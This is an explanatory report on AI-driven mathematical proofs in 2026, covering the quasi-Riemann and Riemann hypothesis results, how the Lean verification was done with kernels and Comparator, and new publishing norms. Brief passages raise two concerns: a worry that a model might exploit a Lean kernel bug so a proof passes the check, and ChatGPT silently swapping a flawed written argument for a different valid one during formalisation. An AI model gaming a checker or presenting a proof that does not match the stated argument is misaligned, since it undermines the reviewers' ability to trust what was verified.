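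### The zeta function and its zeros

The result that attracted most attention concerns the zeta function, which for any number s above 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

At s = 2, for example, it equals π²/6, or about 1.645. The sum runs over all the whole numbers, but Leonhard Euler found that it equals a product over the primes alone:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2^(−s)) × 1/(1 − 3^(−s)) × 1/(1 − 5^(−s)) × …

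Every whole number factors into primes in exactly one way, so multiplying out the right-hand side gives each term of the sum once.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to every complex number s except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All its other zeros lie in the vertical strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the line down the middle of this strip, where the real part is exactly 1/2.

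*The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) defines the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, as the claim that no zero has a real part above some fixed number θ below 1. Before October, number theorists could rule out zeros only in a sliver that runs along the edge of the strip and gets thinner higher up. OpenAI's model proved the hypothesis with θ = 7/8. The zeros are symmetrical about the middle line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and the theorem rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Levent Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

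The theorem also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to the zeta function and help to count the primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37. It therefore rules out Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros of these functions extremely close to 1. Number theorists had needed to allow for them in their proofs for decades.

### What the zeros imply about primes

Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x. The standard estimate for it is

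Li(x) = ∫₂ˣ dt/ln t.

There are 78,498 primes up to one million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large this error can become.

The connection is easiest to see if each prime counts with a weight. Let ψ(x) be the total of ln p over all powers of primes p up to x. For x = 10, the powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the total is 3 ln 2 + 2 ln 3 + ln 5 + ln 7, or about 7.83. An exact formula links this count to the zeros:

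ψ(x) = x − Σ x^ρ/ρ − (small terms),

where the sum runs over every zero ρ in the strip. If the real part of ρ is β, then x^ρ has size x^β. Each zero therefore contributes a wave that grows like x^β, and the zeros furthest to the right can cause the largest errors. If no zero has a real part above θ, it follows that

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C x^θ ln x

for some constant C. The Riemann hypothesis gives C√x ln x, and OpenAI's theorem gives C x^(7/8) ln x. Earlier theorems showed that the error was smaller than x, but could not bring it below x^0.999 or any other fixed power less than 1.

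There are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes up to x = 10⁸⁰. If C is 1, the new theorem limits the error in the estimated count to at most about 2 × 10⁷², which guarantees roughly the first five digits. The full hypothesis would limit the error to at most about 2 × 10⁴², which guarantees roughly the first 35.

The weaker bound is enough for many purposes, because the argument only needs an error smaller than x by a factor of some fixed power of x. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and called the implications "staggering". Leech and colleagues see no practical use for the theorem. It removes the need for randomness in some primality tests, but the randomized versions are already fast.

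### How number theorists unpacked the proof

The model's paper is 199 pages long, but it was easy to confirm what it proved. Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, and that someone outside OpenAI repeated the check. For the zeta function alone, one line is enough:

```
theorem no_zeros (s : ℂ) (h : 7 / 8 < s.re) : riemannZeta s ≠ 0
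```

Here `s.re` is the real part of s. The function is infinite at s = 1, but Mathlib happens to give it a nonzero value there, so the statement needs no exception.

Understanding why the theorem is true was harder. Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology were well placed to do this because the proof uses techniques that they had pioneered. They and other specialists started at once, and by 19 October Quanta Magazine had reported that, unlike other recent AI proofs, this one had been "unpacked by human experts". Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", whereas number theorists had long expected that any such proof would need new concepts.

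The argument uses the reciprocal of the zeta function, which becomes infinite wherever the function is zero. The reciprocal is also a sum:

1/ζ(s) = 1 − 1/2^s − 1/3^s − 1/5^s + 1/6^s − 1/7^s + 1/10^s − …

The sum omits numbers with a repeated prime factor, such as 4. The others get a plus sign if they have an even number of prime factors and a minus sign if odd. If the pluses and minuses among the numbers up to X always balance to within about X^(7/8), then the sum stays finite whenever the real part of s is above 7/8, so the zeta function has no zeros there. Number theorists have understood this for more than a century, but nobody could prove directly that the signs balance so well.

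The model's proof is indirect. It treats the zeta function as one of a large family of similar functions and considers how far to the right any of their zeros reach. Call that limit β, and suppose it is greater than 7/8. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a follow-up paper, shows how an argument of this type ends:

1. One estimate shows that a specially built quantity is small.
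2. A second estimate shows that this quantity is very close to an expression containing the reciprocal of a function in the family, so that expression is small too.
3. It is so small that the reciprocal must stay finite even slightly to the left of β. This works for every function in the family.
4. But at least one of the functions has a zero to the right of that point, where its reciprocal is infinite. This is a contradiction, so β cannot be greater than 7/8.

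According to Leech and colleagues, the model's paper presents its main contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible, but it also proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating sums of this kind.

Some of the known ideas concern cubic Gauss sums. For a prime p, the cubic Gauss sum is the total of cos(2πn³/p) for every n from 0 to p − 1. When p is 7, the cubes leave remainders of 0, 1, 1, 6, 1, 6 and 6 when divided by 7, and the sum is about 4.74. In 1846 Ernst Kummer noticed that these sums were large and positive more often than he expected. Roger Heath-Brown and Samuel Patterson proved in 1979 that this tendency fades among larger primes. In 2021 Dunn and Radziwiłł assumed a general form of the Riemann hypothesis and confirmed Patterson's prediction of how much of the tendency remains. Their techniques later helped to prove part of that hypothesis.

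*Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026) gives a shorter proof with fourth powers in place of cubes. Its author supplied the idea, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a first version, and the author improved it. Three error terms limit the result, with savings of about X^(1/576), X^(1/600) and X^(65/1152). The smallest saving, X^(1/600), puts the boundary at 1 − 1/600, or 599/600. This is far weaker than 7/8, but any fixed boundary below 1 is enough for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

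Other mathematicians quickly extended the theorem. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lowered the boundary below 7/8 within a week of the release, though the method in *Amplified moments* cannot lower it to 0.87. *Averages of Artin characters and their relation to the Davenport–Heilbronn theorem* (2026) reports that Cureton and Thorner used Axiom Math's AxiomProver system to prove a version for the zeta function of every number field. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) went further. People could evidently work with the proof, but several of these papers also relied on AI, so they are weaker evidence that people understand it than Dunn's and Radziwiłł's own accounts.

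Authors also differed in how far they trusted the result. *Averages of Artin characters* uses the new theorems to improve its own, and notes that OpenAI's had a Lean proof. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) treats the 7/8 boundary as an assumption, because its author had examined neither the proof nor the formal version. The constant Λ is zero exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. If every zero lies within a distance d of the middle line, Λ is at most 2d². The 7/8 boundary gives d = 3/8 and a bound of about 0.28, which is worse than the 0.2 already proved, but a further argument lowers it to about 0.14. The full proof in November made this bound obsolete within weeks.

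*Will AI kill off the mathematician?* (Ball, 2026) quotes James Maynard of Oxford calling the quasi-Riemann theorem "the most important result in analytic number theory for the past 100 years".

### Complaints about the rest

Few of the other papers got this sort of attention. In *This is normal bad work*, a guest post on Tao's blog, the mathematician Sophie Huiberts (2026) argued that anyone who proves a theorem takes on a duty to the field. In her view, authors must at least explain what they did and which steps are new, and if an earlier paper explained an important idea badly, they should explain it better.

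Huiberts thought OpenAI's papers were "all easy rejects" by this standard. They did not properly credit ideas, they contained serious errors, and some were missing promised computer code. The proofs were extremely hard to follow. OpenAI had also spread 372 results over 719 files, the number left after the withdrawals.

That is fewer than two files per problem, but the files depend on one another. Retraction Watch reports that one wrong sign led to the three withdrawals by invalidating an argument in one paper and a construction that two others used. Another paper, 62 pages long, is about whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new results from the same release, so a reader who wants to verify it has to check all three papers.

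By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for frontier research. The total of 17 withdrawn or repaired papers out of 722 includes only errors that people had found in four days, so it doesn't show how many papers are wrong.

Huiberts also objected that OpenAI published its own versions of some results while ChatGPT users who had already found them were still writing them up properly. She said that a person who gets a proof from a model will usually take responsibility for explaining it, and that OpenAI neither did this nor left its customers the chance. She did not accuse the company of theft. Jaffe and Quinn had described a similar danger in 1993, that nobody would finish work once someone else had taken the credit for it. Specialists did take up the quasi-Riemann hypothesis at once because it was famous, but anyone who spends months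 explaining an obscure result among the other 371 has much less to gain.

She called the release normal progress for the technology, or at least for what would be available two months later. Alpöge's proof of a much stronger theorem less than six weeks after her post supports this. Her claim that experts would soon have found similar results "with or without LLM prompting" is harder to accept, at least for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, because people had tried for well over a century to rule out zeros in any fixed part of the strip.

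Ball heard similar complaints at a crowded Royal Society meeting in London in late October. One speaker compared the papers to the undigested notebooks of a mathematical genius. Others resented having to do the work of understanding the results, which the company had skipped. The audience applauded when someone accused AI companies of acting in bad faith. Maynard was more hopeful and expected "a golden age of mathematical discovery".

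### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had considered such concerns before the release and had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In its announcement, OpenAI promised better citations and explanations in future papers. It also promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results, and it keeps a public record of withdrawals and repairs.

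On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One is that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain problems, is false. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes a different approach to these results, in which OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to study each result and advise on how to release it. OpenAI now described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". It thereby conceded much of Huiberts's criticism, since raw data is not a finished paper, but it still left most of the explaining to people outside the company.

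There seems to be no count of how many of the October results people had checked or understood by December. The nearest substitute is the number of Lean proofs, but according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the formal statements matched the original problems. *What the Machine Invented* labels 19 of its 38 groups as having a formal proof of the main result, but its review did not include running those proofs, and it warns against treating the 19 as fully inspected.

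A formal proof may also differ from the paper that comes with it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* cites a preprint arguing that parts of OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof, including an estimate involving pressure, do not match the Lean version. The theorem is still true, because Lean checked the formal proof. But someone who studies the paper to learn why the theorem is true may be following a different argument from the one Lean checked.

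## The Riemann hypothesis proof and how it was checked, November and December 2026

OpenAI's October theorem ruled out zeros of the zeta function in a quarter of the strip where they could lie. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof that every zero in the strip lies on its middle line, which is the full Riemann hypothesis. He published the proof only as Lean code, with a four-page note instead of a paper. Within about a day, others had confirmed that it was correct, but nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

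### Seventeen million lines

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier 2026) describes an archive of 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of code and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The archive is roughly seven times the size of Mathlib and has almost no comments. Alpöge had also drafted a prose version with Claude, but it was more than 250,000 pages long and he chose not to publish it. Thomas Bloom said the page count surprised him more than the announcement.

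The code also proves the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function. OpenAI's theorem had also covered these functions. People call this statement the generalized Riemann hypothesis, although many use that name for a claim about much wider families of functions, which the code does not prove.

Alpöge got the proof through repeated, expert-guided work rather than a single prompt. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that describes months of this work and contrasts it with OpenAI's October release. Alpöge's own note gives a shorter timeline of just under six weeks, from 6 October (the day of OpenAI's release) to 16 November. He credits Claude with the decisive idea. Because a number theorist guided the work throughout, the proof is not an autonomous result, unlike the refutation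 of the unit distance conjecture.

People noticed that the announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge wrote that the cynical explanation for the timing was false, though he also said he had discussed a constraint on the timing with the company's leaders.

### What the note reveals about the method

The argument is derived from Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for equations modulo a prime. For example, the equation y² = x³ + 1 has roughly p solutions when x and y are remainders after division by a prime p. The theorem is that, for p above 3, the number of solutions differs from p by at most 2√p. When p is 7, there are 11 solutions, and the difference of 4 is within the limit of about 5.3.

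Stepanov's trick is to build a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at every solution. The polynomial (x − 2)³, for example, has a zero of multiplicity 3 at 2. A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity. So if a polynomial of degree 1,050 has a zero of multiplicity at least 10 at each value of x that gives a solution, there are at most 105 such values.

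Sums over ordinary primes have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. According to Maier, Claude's idea was to imitate multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns a highly symmetric function belonging to one group of symmetries into a function belonging to another. The chain's length grows like the square root of the sum's length, so a sum 100 times as long needs a chain about ten times as long.

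The rest of the note is mostly a list of ingredients from across number theory. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the field's work from the last 50 years. Tao's first impression was that it needed the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a vast set of proposed links between number theory and symmetry. Alpöge admits that he has not yet mastered large parts of it.

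### Reading the statement

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard published Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to judging AI-written Lean code. He recommends asking whether the formal statement is the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. Volunteers used his four questions as a checklist for Alpöge's proof.

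Buzzard gives an example of a bad statement using Fermat's Last Theorem. An author might write that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n of 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will still compile it, but will reject every attempted proof.

Reading a formal statement can take a lot of work. In November a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib did not yet have. The company Axiom had just announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had read them carefully.

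The Riemann hypothesis was much easier, because Mathlib already contained it. With the variables renamed, the statement is:

```
∀ z : ℂ, riemannZeta z = 0 → (¬∃ k : ℕ, z = -2 * (k + 1)) →
  z ≠ 1 → z.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number z, and z is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of z is 1/2. The condition on negative even numbers excludes the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians already knew about.

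Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis left out the condition z ≠ 1, until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the trouble at 1. The zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. The construction that Mathlib uses, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, happens to give about −0.977. If this arbitrary value had been 0, the first version would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes.

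The statements about Dirichlet L-functions were not in Mathlib, so people had to read them in Alpöge's release. The release considers only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0" would make the statement false, because one of these functions is (1 − 2^(−s)) × ζ(s), and its first factor is zero at 2πi/ln 2, or about 9.06i, which has real part 0. To trust all five main theorems, a person has to read about twenty lines, plus the Mathlib definitions behind them.

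Volunteers also tested the statement by combining Alpöge's theorem with an existing formalization to prove Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't mention the zeta function. Robin's inequality is that the divisors of every whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than e^γ × n × ln ln n, where γ is a constant of about 0.577. If a faulty definition had made the formal hypothesis trivial, deriving this inequality from it would have been very hard.

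### Compiling the code

Code compiles when Lean processes every file without an error. Anthropic had earlier asked Buzzard to examine its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, and his own computer ran out of memory. He refused to say anything about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, isolated from his other files, because an AI-written program could in theory delete them.

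Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compiled Alpöge's whole archive on the day of the release. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), he reports no errors. He also found that the Mathlib files in his build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code by the next afternoon and got the same exported proof.

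### Comparing the theorem with the statement

A correct statement and working code are not enough if the code proves something else under the same name. Here is a complete toy example:

```
import Mathlib

def IsPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  2 ≤ n ∧ ∃ d, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n

theorem goldbach (k : ℕ) (h : 2 ≤ k) :
    ∃ p q, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q ∧ p + q = 2 * k :=
  ⟨k, k, ⟨h, 1, fun _ => Or.inl rfl⟩,
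    ⟨h, 1, fun _ => Or.inl rfl⟩, by omega⟩
```

One wrong symbol in the definition of a prime makes the theorem trivial, although it looks like Goldbach's 1742 conjecture that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. The definition should require every divisor d of n to be either 1 or n, which is written with ∀ in Lean. It uses ∃ instead, so only some divisor has to be 1 or n, and d = 1 always meets that condition. Every number from 2 upwards therefore counts as prime, and the theorem follows from 2k = k + k. The proof contains no `sorry` and no extra axiom, and the kernel correctly accepts it because it proves the theorem as stated.

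A reader can spot the trick in a ten-line file, but not in an archive of 17 million lines. To catch it there, someone else writes a short challenge file containing the intended statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. A program called Comparator then checks that the theorem in the archive has exactly the same statement, including every definition it depends on. It also lists the axioms and has one or more kernels check the proof. For the toy example, the challenge file would use Mathlib's definition of a prime, so Comparator would report a mismatch.

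Eleven months earlier, Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, had asked for thorough testing of Comparator so that it would be ready when somebody needed it. In the discussion that followed, Elliot Glazer imagined a website with a text box where anyone could paste in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and learn whether it worked. Alpöge's exported proof takes up more than 61 gigabytes, which is too large to paste into a text box.

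The challenge file imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a separate tool that does the same job, but was written differently, both confirmed that Alpöge had proved the intended statements. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

### Bugs in the kernel

The remaining danger was a mistake in Lean itself. In 2025 Mario Carneiro had found a bug in the kernel that could have let it accept a false proof, and the developers fixed it. In the same year, some proofs published by the Chinese company DeepSeek turned out to be invalid because of a different bug. When a particular tactic failed, Lean sometimes closed the goal with a hidden `sorry` and gave no warning. Listing the axioms those proofs used would have exposed this problem.

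In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people found a burst of new bugs in 2026 because AI models had become very good at looking for them. Some users worried that a model asked for a difficult proof might find a bug and exploit it. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen a model do this unless someone told it to.

The usual protection is to have several independently written programs check the same proof, since they are unlikely to share a bug. They read an exported copy that contains only the proof, so any malicious code in the original files cannot affect them. Sutherland recorded when each check of Alpöge's proof finished on 20 November:

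| Check | Time (UTC) |
|---|---|
| Archive compiles | 16:43 |
| Lean's kernel accepts every file | about 18:17 |
| nanoda, a kernel written in the language Rust, accepts the exported proof | 19:05 |
| con-leche accepts the exported proof and confirms the five statements | 21:19 |
| lean4lean, another independent kernel, accepts every file | about 21:55 |

A few checks ended without a result. An older version of con-leche could not handle one kind of definition in the proof, and lean4lean reached its default limit on five files, then accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. Some slower checks of the complete export were still running on 22 November. None of the programs rejected anything. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance "anything is fishy here is approximately zero".

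Breitner had written con-leche only that autumn, and it comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. An experimental checker he built earlier shows how such a guarantee can work. It interpreted every Lean expression as a set, with false propositions as the empty set. Anything the checker accepted as a proof of a proposition had to belong to that proposition's set. The empty set has no members, so the checker could not accept a proof of a false proposition.

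The experimental program had to justify every step of every proof in this way, which made it too slow to use. Con-leche has a single proof about the program itself, so it can run at full speed. It checked all 1.5 million declarations in just over three minutes. Gonthier had used the same strategy for the four colour theorem in 2005.

This guarantee also covers possible flaws in the design of Lean's logic, which would affect every correctly written checker. It still depends on set theory being consistent and the computers working properly. And con-leche would accept the toy proof of Goldbach's conjecture, because that proof is valid for the definition it uses.

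On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in Alpöge's proof. A doubter has to trust only the software and a handful of definitions that specialists had examined before anyone knew there would be a proof.

### A shorter proof and the first guides

Confirming the proof did little to help mathematicians understand it. Tao ranked it as the least digested of the three results he reported on 20 November, behind the new proofs about the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations. He thought having at least a human author to talk to would help. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years.

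Volunteers first tried to shrink the code. In *Riemann Hypothesis Proof Code Cut by 99.5%*, Jay (2026) reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of it. The rest builds the tools, including whole theories that Mathlib lacked. Automatically deleting unused material could remove only about 8 percent of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a complete rewrite. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. A second edition, with documentation for human readers, has about 300,000 lines. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to build on a powerful rented machine, while an ordinary computer can build the compact edition in one or two hours.

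At the original's ratio of pages to lines, 76,000 lines would come to a little under 1,300 pages. This estimate is probably low, because each line of the compact edition contains more. Still, 1,300 pages is a more plausible length for a readable proof than 250,000, and people have published proofs of that size before.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks on the compact edition. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), he reports that six kernels accepted it, including the slow ones that were still checking the original a few days earlier. Comparator confirmed that it proves the same five statements. The rewrite uses a different version of Mathlib from the original release. Sutherland found that the main definitions are the same in both versions but that some definitions they depend on differ, and he says he has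 not formally checked that the two versions are equivalent. This hardly affects confidence in the result, because each proof has passed its own checks.

Rubinstein has also gone furthest in explaining the argument. With help from Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini, he wrote a 265-page guide to the part about the zeta function, and its second version appeared on 22 November. The guide shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It is natural that such a bound should control the zeros, because an exact formula links them to the primes.

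The difficult part is the inequality. Rubinstein's guide reduces it to thirteen further statements in classical language and proves none of them outright. It works through the simplest case in full and lists what still needs writing up. Readers can now follow the outer layer of the argument, but they still have to rely on the Lean code for the central step.

Specialists had to recover the argument from code, and no complete readable proof had appeared by early December. Alpöge expects people to simplify the argument enormously, and plans to write it up and give talks. In October, specialists had worked through the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks, but they had a 199-page paper to start from and two of them had invented the main techniques.

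### Masullo's draft

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also aimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. In *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026), Vakil wrote that the draft was "all human, with no AI". Masullo said it reflected 12 years of work, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026).

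Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been reading the draft for months and sending Masullo detailed comments. Vakil and his colleagues had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the draft and show it to enough other specialists before announcing anything. After Alpöge's release, Vakil thought it best to publish the draft as it stood, and asked people to check it, formalize it and fill any small gaps.

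About eight hours later he added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. The update, as Torres quotes it, leaves unclear what the problems were and whether Masullo could repair them. The draft is therefore an unfinished attempt at a proof that may still contain good ideas.

A specialist could read Masullo's draft and ask Masullo about any page, but months of expert attention had not settled whether it was right. Software checked Alpöge's code and confirmed the proof in hours, but this did not help anyone follow the argument. Alpöge's proof also does not show that Masullo's draft is correct, because a true theorem can have a wrong proof.

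AI models also made finding faults in the draft much faster than it would have been a few years earlier. Referees spent years on Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, while Masullo's first anonymous critics needed less than a day. But an error report is not a formal check, so somebody still has to decide whether each reported error is real.

### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

Alpöge's code has no full written proof beside it. Most AI proofs also come with a paper, but Lean may not have checked the argument in that paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) explains why. When people ask an AI system to translate a written proof into Lean, they usually call the attempt a success if Lean accepts the result, so the system can correct or replace the argument along the way.

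They gave ChatGPT a bad proof that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The bad proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and treats both factors as nonnegative. But x − 1 is negative when x is below 1, and the factorisation is wrong anyway. At x = 0 it gives −1, while p(0) is 1. The right factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which does prove the theorem because a square is never negative. When they asked ChatGPT to put the bad argument into Lean, it used the right factorisation and Lean accepted the proof. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

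In another test, the written proof was correct, but ChatGPT produced a valid Lean proof that used a shorter argument. Checking the Lean proof therefore did not show whether the written proof was correct.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's September proof about Navier–Stokes. One lemma in the paper uses derivatives of a given function to limit the size of the solution to an equation. The paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the function to control m derivatives of the solution, whereas the Lean code uses m + 5.

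The Lean proof needs the extra derivative because it adds up infinitely many waves differently from the paper. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near r is roughly proportional to r. The paper bounds each wave's contribution by 1/r³, so together they contribute at most about 1/r², and the sum of 1/r² over all r is finite. The Lean proof bounds each contribution by 1/r⁴, which is smaller than necessary and requires one more derivative.

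The difference is probably harmless, because a smooth function has derivatives of every order. A more serious difference is in an estimate involving pressure, where the Lean code proves another bound by another argument, and neither bound obviously implies the other. Bastounis and colleagues say that the paper needs refereeing like any other, but they do not say that it is wrong.

They also prove that no general procedure can faithfully translate every ambiguous piece of mathematical writing. The task is harder, in their sense, than the halting problem of deciding whether any given computer program will eventually stop, which no algorithm can solve. This result is about the worst cases, so it doesn't show how often AI would mistranslate an ordinary paper.

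Buzzard found a simpler kind of mismatch in OpenAI's October collection. By his count, 290 of the theorems had Lean code in November, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily think that Lean had checked the conjecture.

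### Exotic four-dimensional spheres

In OpenAI's next major result, presented in six papers dated 4 December, an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Perelman had settled the original conjecture, about three-dimensional spaces, more than twenty years earlier. The Lean proof of the new result uses a deliberately different argument from the main paper.

The surface of an ordinary ball is a two-dimensional sphere, because two coordinates fix a position on it. The four-dimensional sphere is the corresponding surface of a ball in five-dimensional space. Two spaces are topologically the same if some one-to-one correspondence between them is continuous in both directions, and smoothly the same if some such correspondence is smooth in both directions. The conjecture was that any smooth space topologically the same as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly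 the same as it.

GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) uses the function y = x³ to show that a correspondence can be continuous in both directions without being smooth in both. The function matches the real line with itself, and both it and its inverse, the cube root, are continuous. But the cube root has a vertical tangent at 0, so it is not smooth there. The line is still smoothly equivalent to itself, because y = x is a smooth match. To refute the conjecture, the model had to find a space for which every possible correspondence fails to be smooth.

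Mathematicians do this with invariants, quantities that must be equal for any two spaces that are smoothly the same. If an invariant differs, the spaces are not smoothly the same. The main paper uses the lasagna module, an invariant that Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had developed. It describes surfaces inside a four-dimensional space with some small balls removed. Each surface meets the edge of each ball in a set of tangled loops, and Khovanov homology, an existing theory of knots, supplies algebraic labels for the loops. Certain labelled surfaces count as equivalent, and the module records which remain different.

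The Lean proof reaches the same conclusion with nonabelian monopoles, which are solutions of certain equations from physics. Counting them in a suitable way gives another invariant. Morrison (2026) noted the next day, in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, that only this second argument had a Lean proof.

The formal theorem states only that the conjecture is false, so a single exotic sphere is enough to prove it. The papers go much further and run to about 465 pages, according to Yang (2026) in *OpenAI Claims to Have Solved the Smooth Four-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture*. They include an argument that there are infinitely many exotic four-dimensional spheres, but the Lean proof does not cover this or the other additional results.

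Public checking began on 5 December. OpenAI had not run Lean or Comparator when it added the files to its collection, but GeekRadar cites a separate public build in which Lean accepted the proof with no gaps and only the three standard axioms. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) examined the formal statement and scanned the code, but the group had yet to do its own kernel run. Specialists were starting to read the papers.

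Morrison was delighted that the main paper used lasagna modules, and a little sad that this part had no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison posted an outline of the missing proof and invited mathematicians to correct it and anyone else to use their AIs to work on it.

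## New rules for publishing, hiring and prizes

AI systems now produce proofs faster than specialists can explain them, but mathematicians designed their journals, jobs and prizes when proofs were rare. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for the Netherlands, uses Tao's terms to describe this as a change from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". A correct proof of a hard theorem used to be good evidence that its author understood the subject, because there was hardly any other way to find one. Now a person with a strong model may get a proof without understanding it. Too few people have time to check that a result is new, explain it and judge whether it matters. Between June and December 2026, institutions started to write rules about how to use that time.

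### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 2 June. It came out of a conference in Leiden in September 2025, which had about 60 participants from 10 countries, including philosophers and historians as well as mathematicians. A working group of 16 then spent eight months on the text. One member, Michael Harris of Columbia University, wrote on his blog, Silicon Reckoner (2026), that the authors' relations to AI were "extremely varied".

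The declaration lists five values of mathematical research and a threat to each. It doesn't match its recommendations to the threats, but most of them fit one fairly well:

| Value | Threat | A recommendation that responds to it |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs give certainty and understanding | AI writes plausible arguments that may be wrong, and referees can't keep up | Require human descriptions of central arguments that AI found, and formal proofs where appropriate |
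| Results have authors who take credit and responsibility | Models reuse published ideas without citing them | Search for the sources and credit them, or state that this was impossible |
| Anyone can check an argument without private knowledge or equipment | Jobs and funding start to favour people with access to AI | Disclose tools and computing power, and pay for public alternatives |
| Mathematicians judge work by shared standards | Companies announce results in press releases before anyone can evaluate them | Keep publishing in peer-reviewed venues |
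| Researchers choose their own questions and build up expert knowledge | Companies favour questions that suit AI | Set up research laboratories independent of industry |

It also says that credit and responsibility belong to people and that nobody should give them to automated systems.

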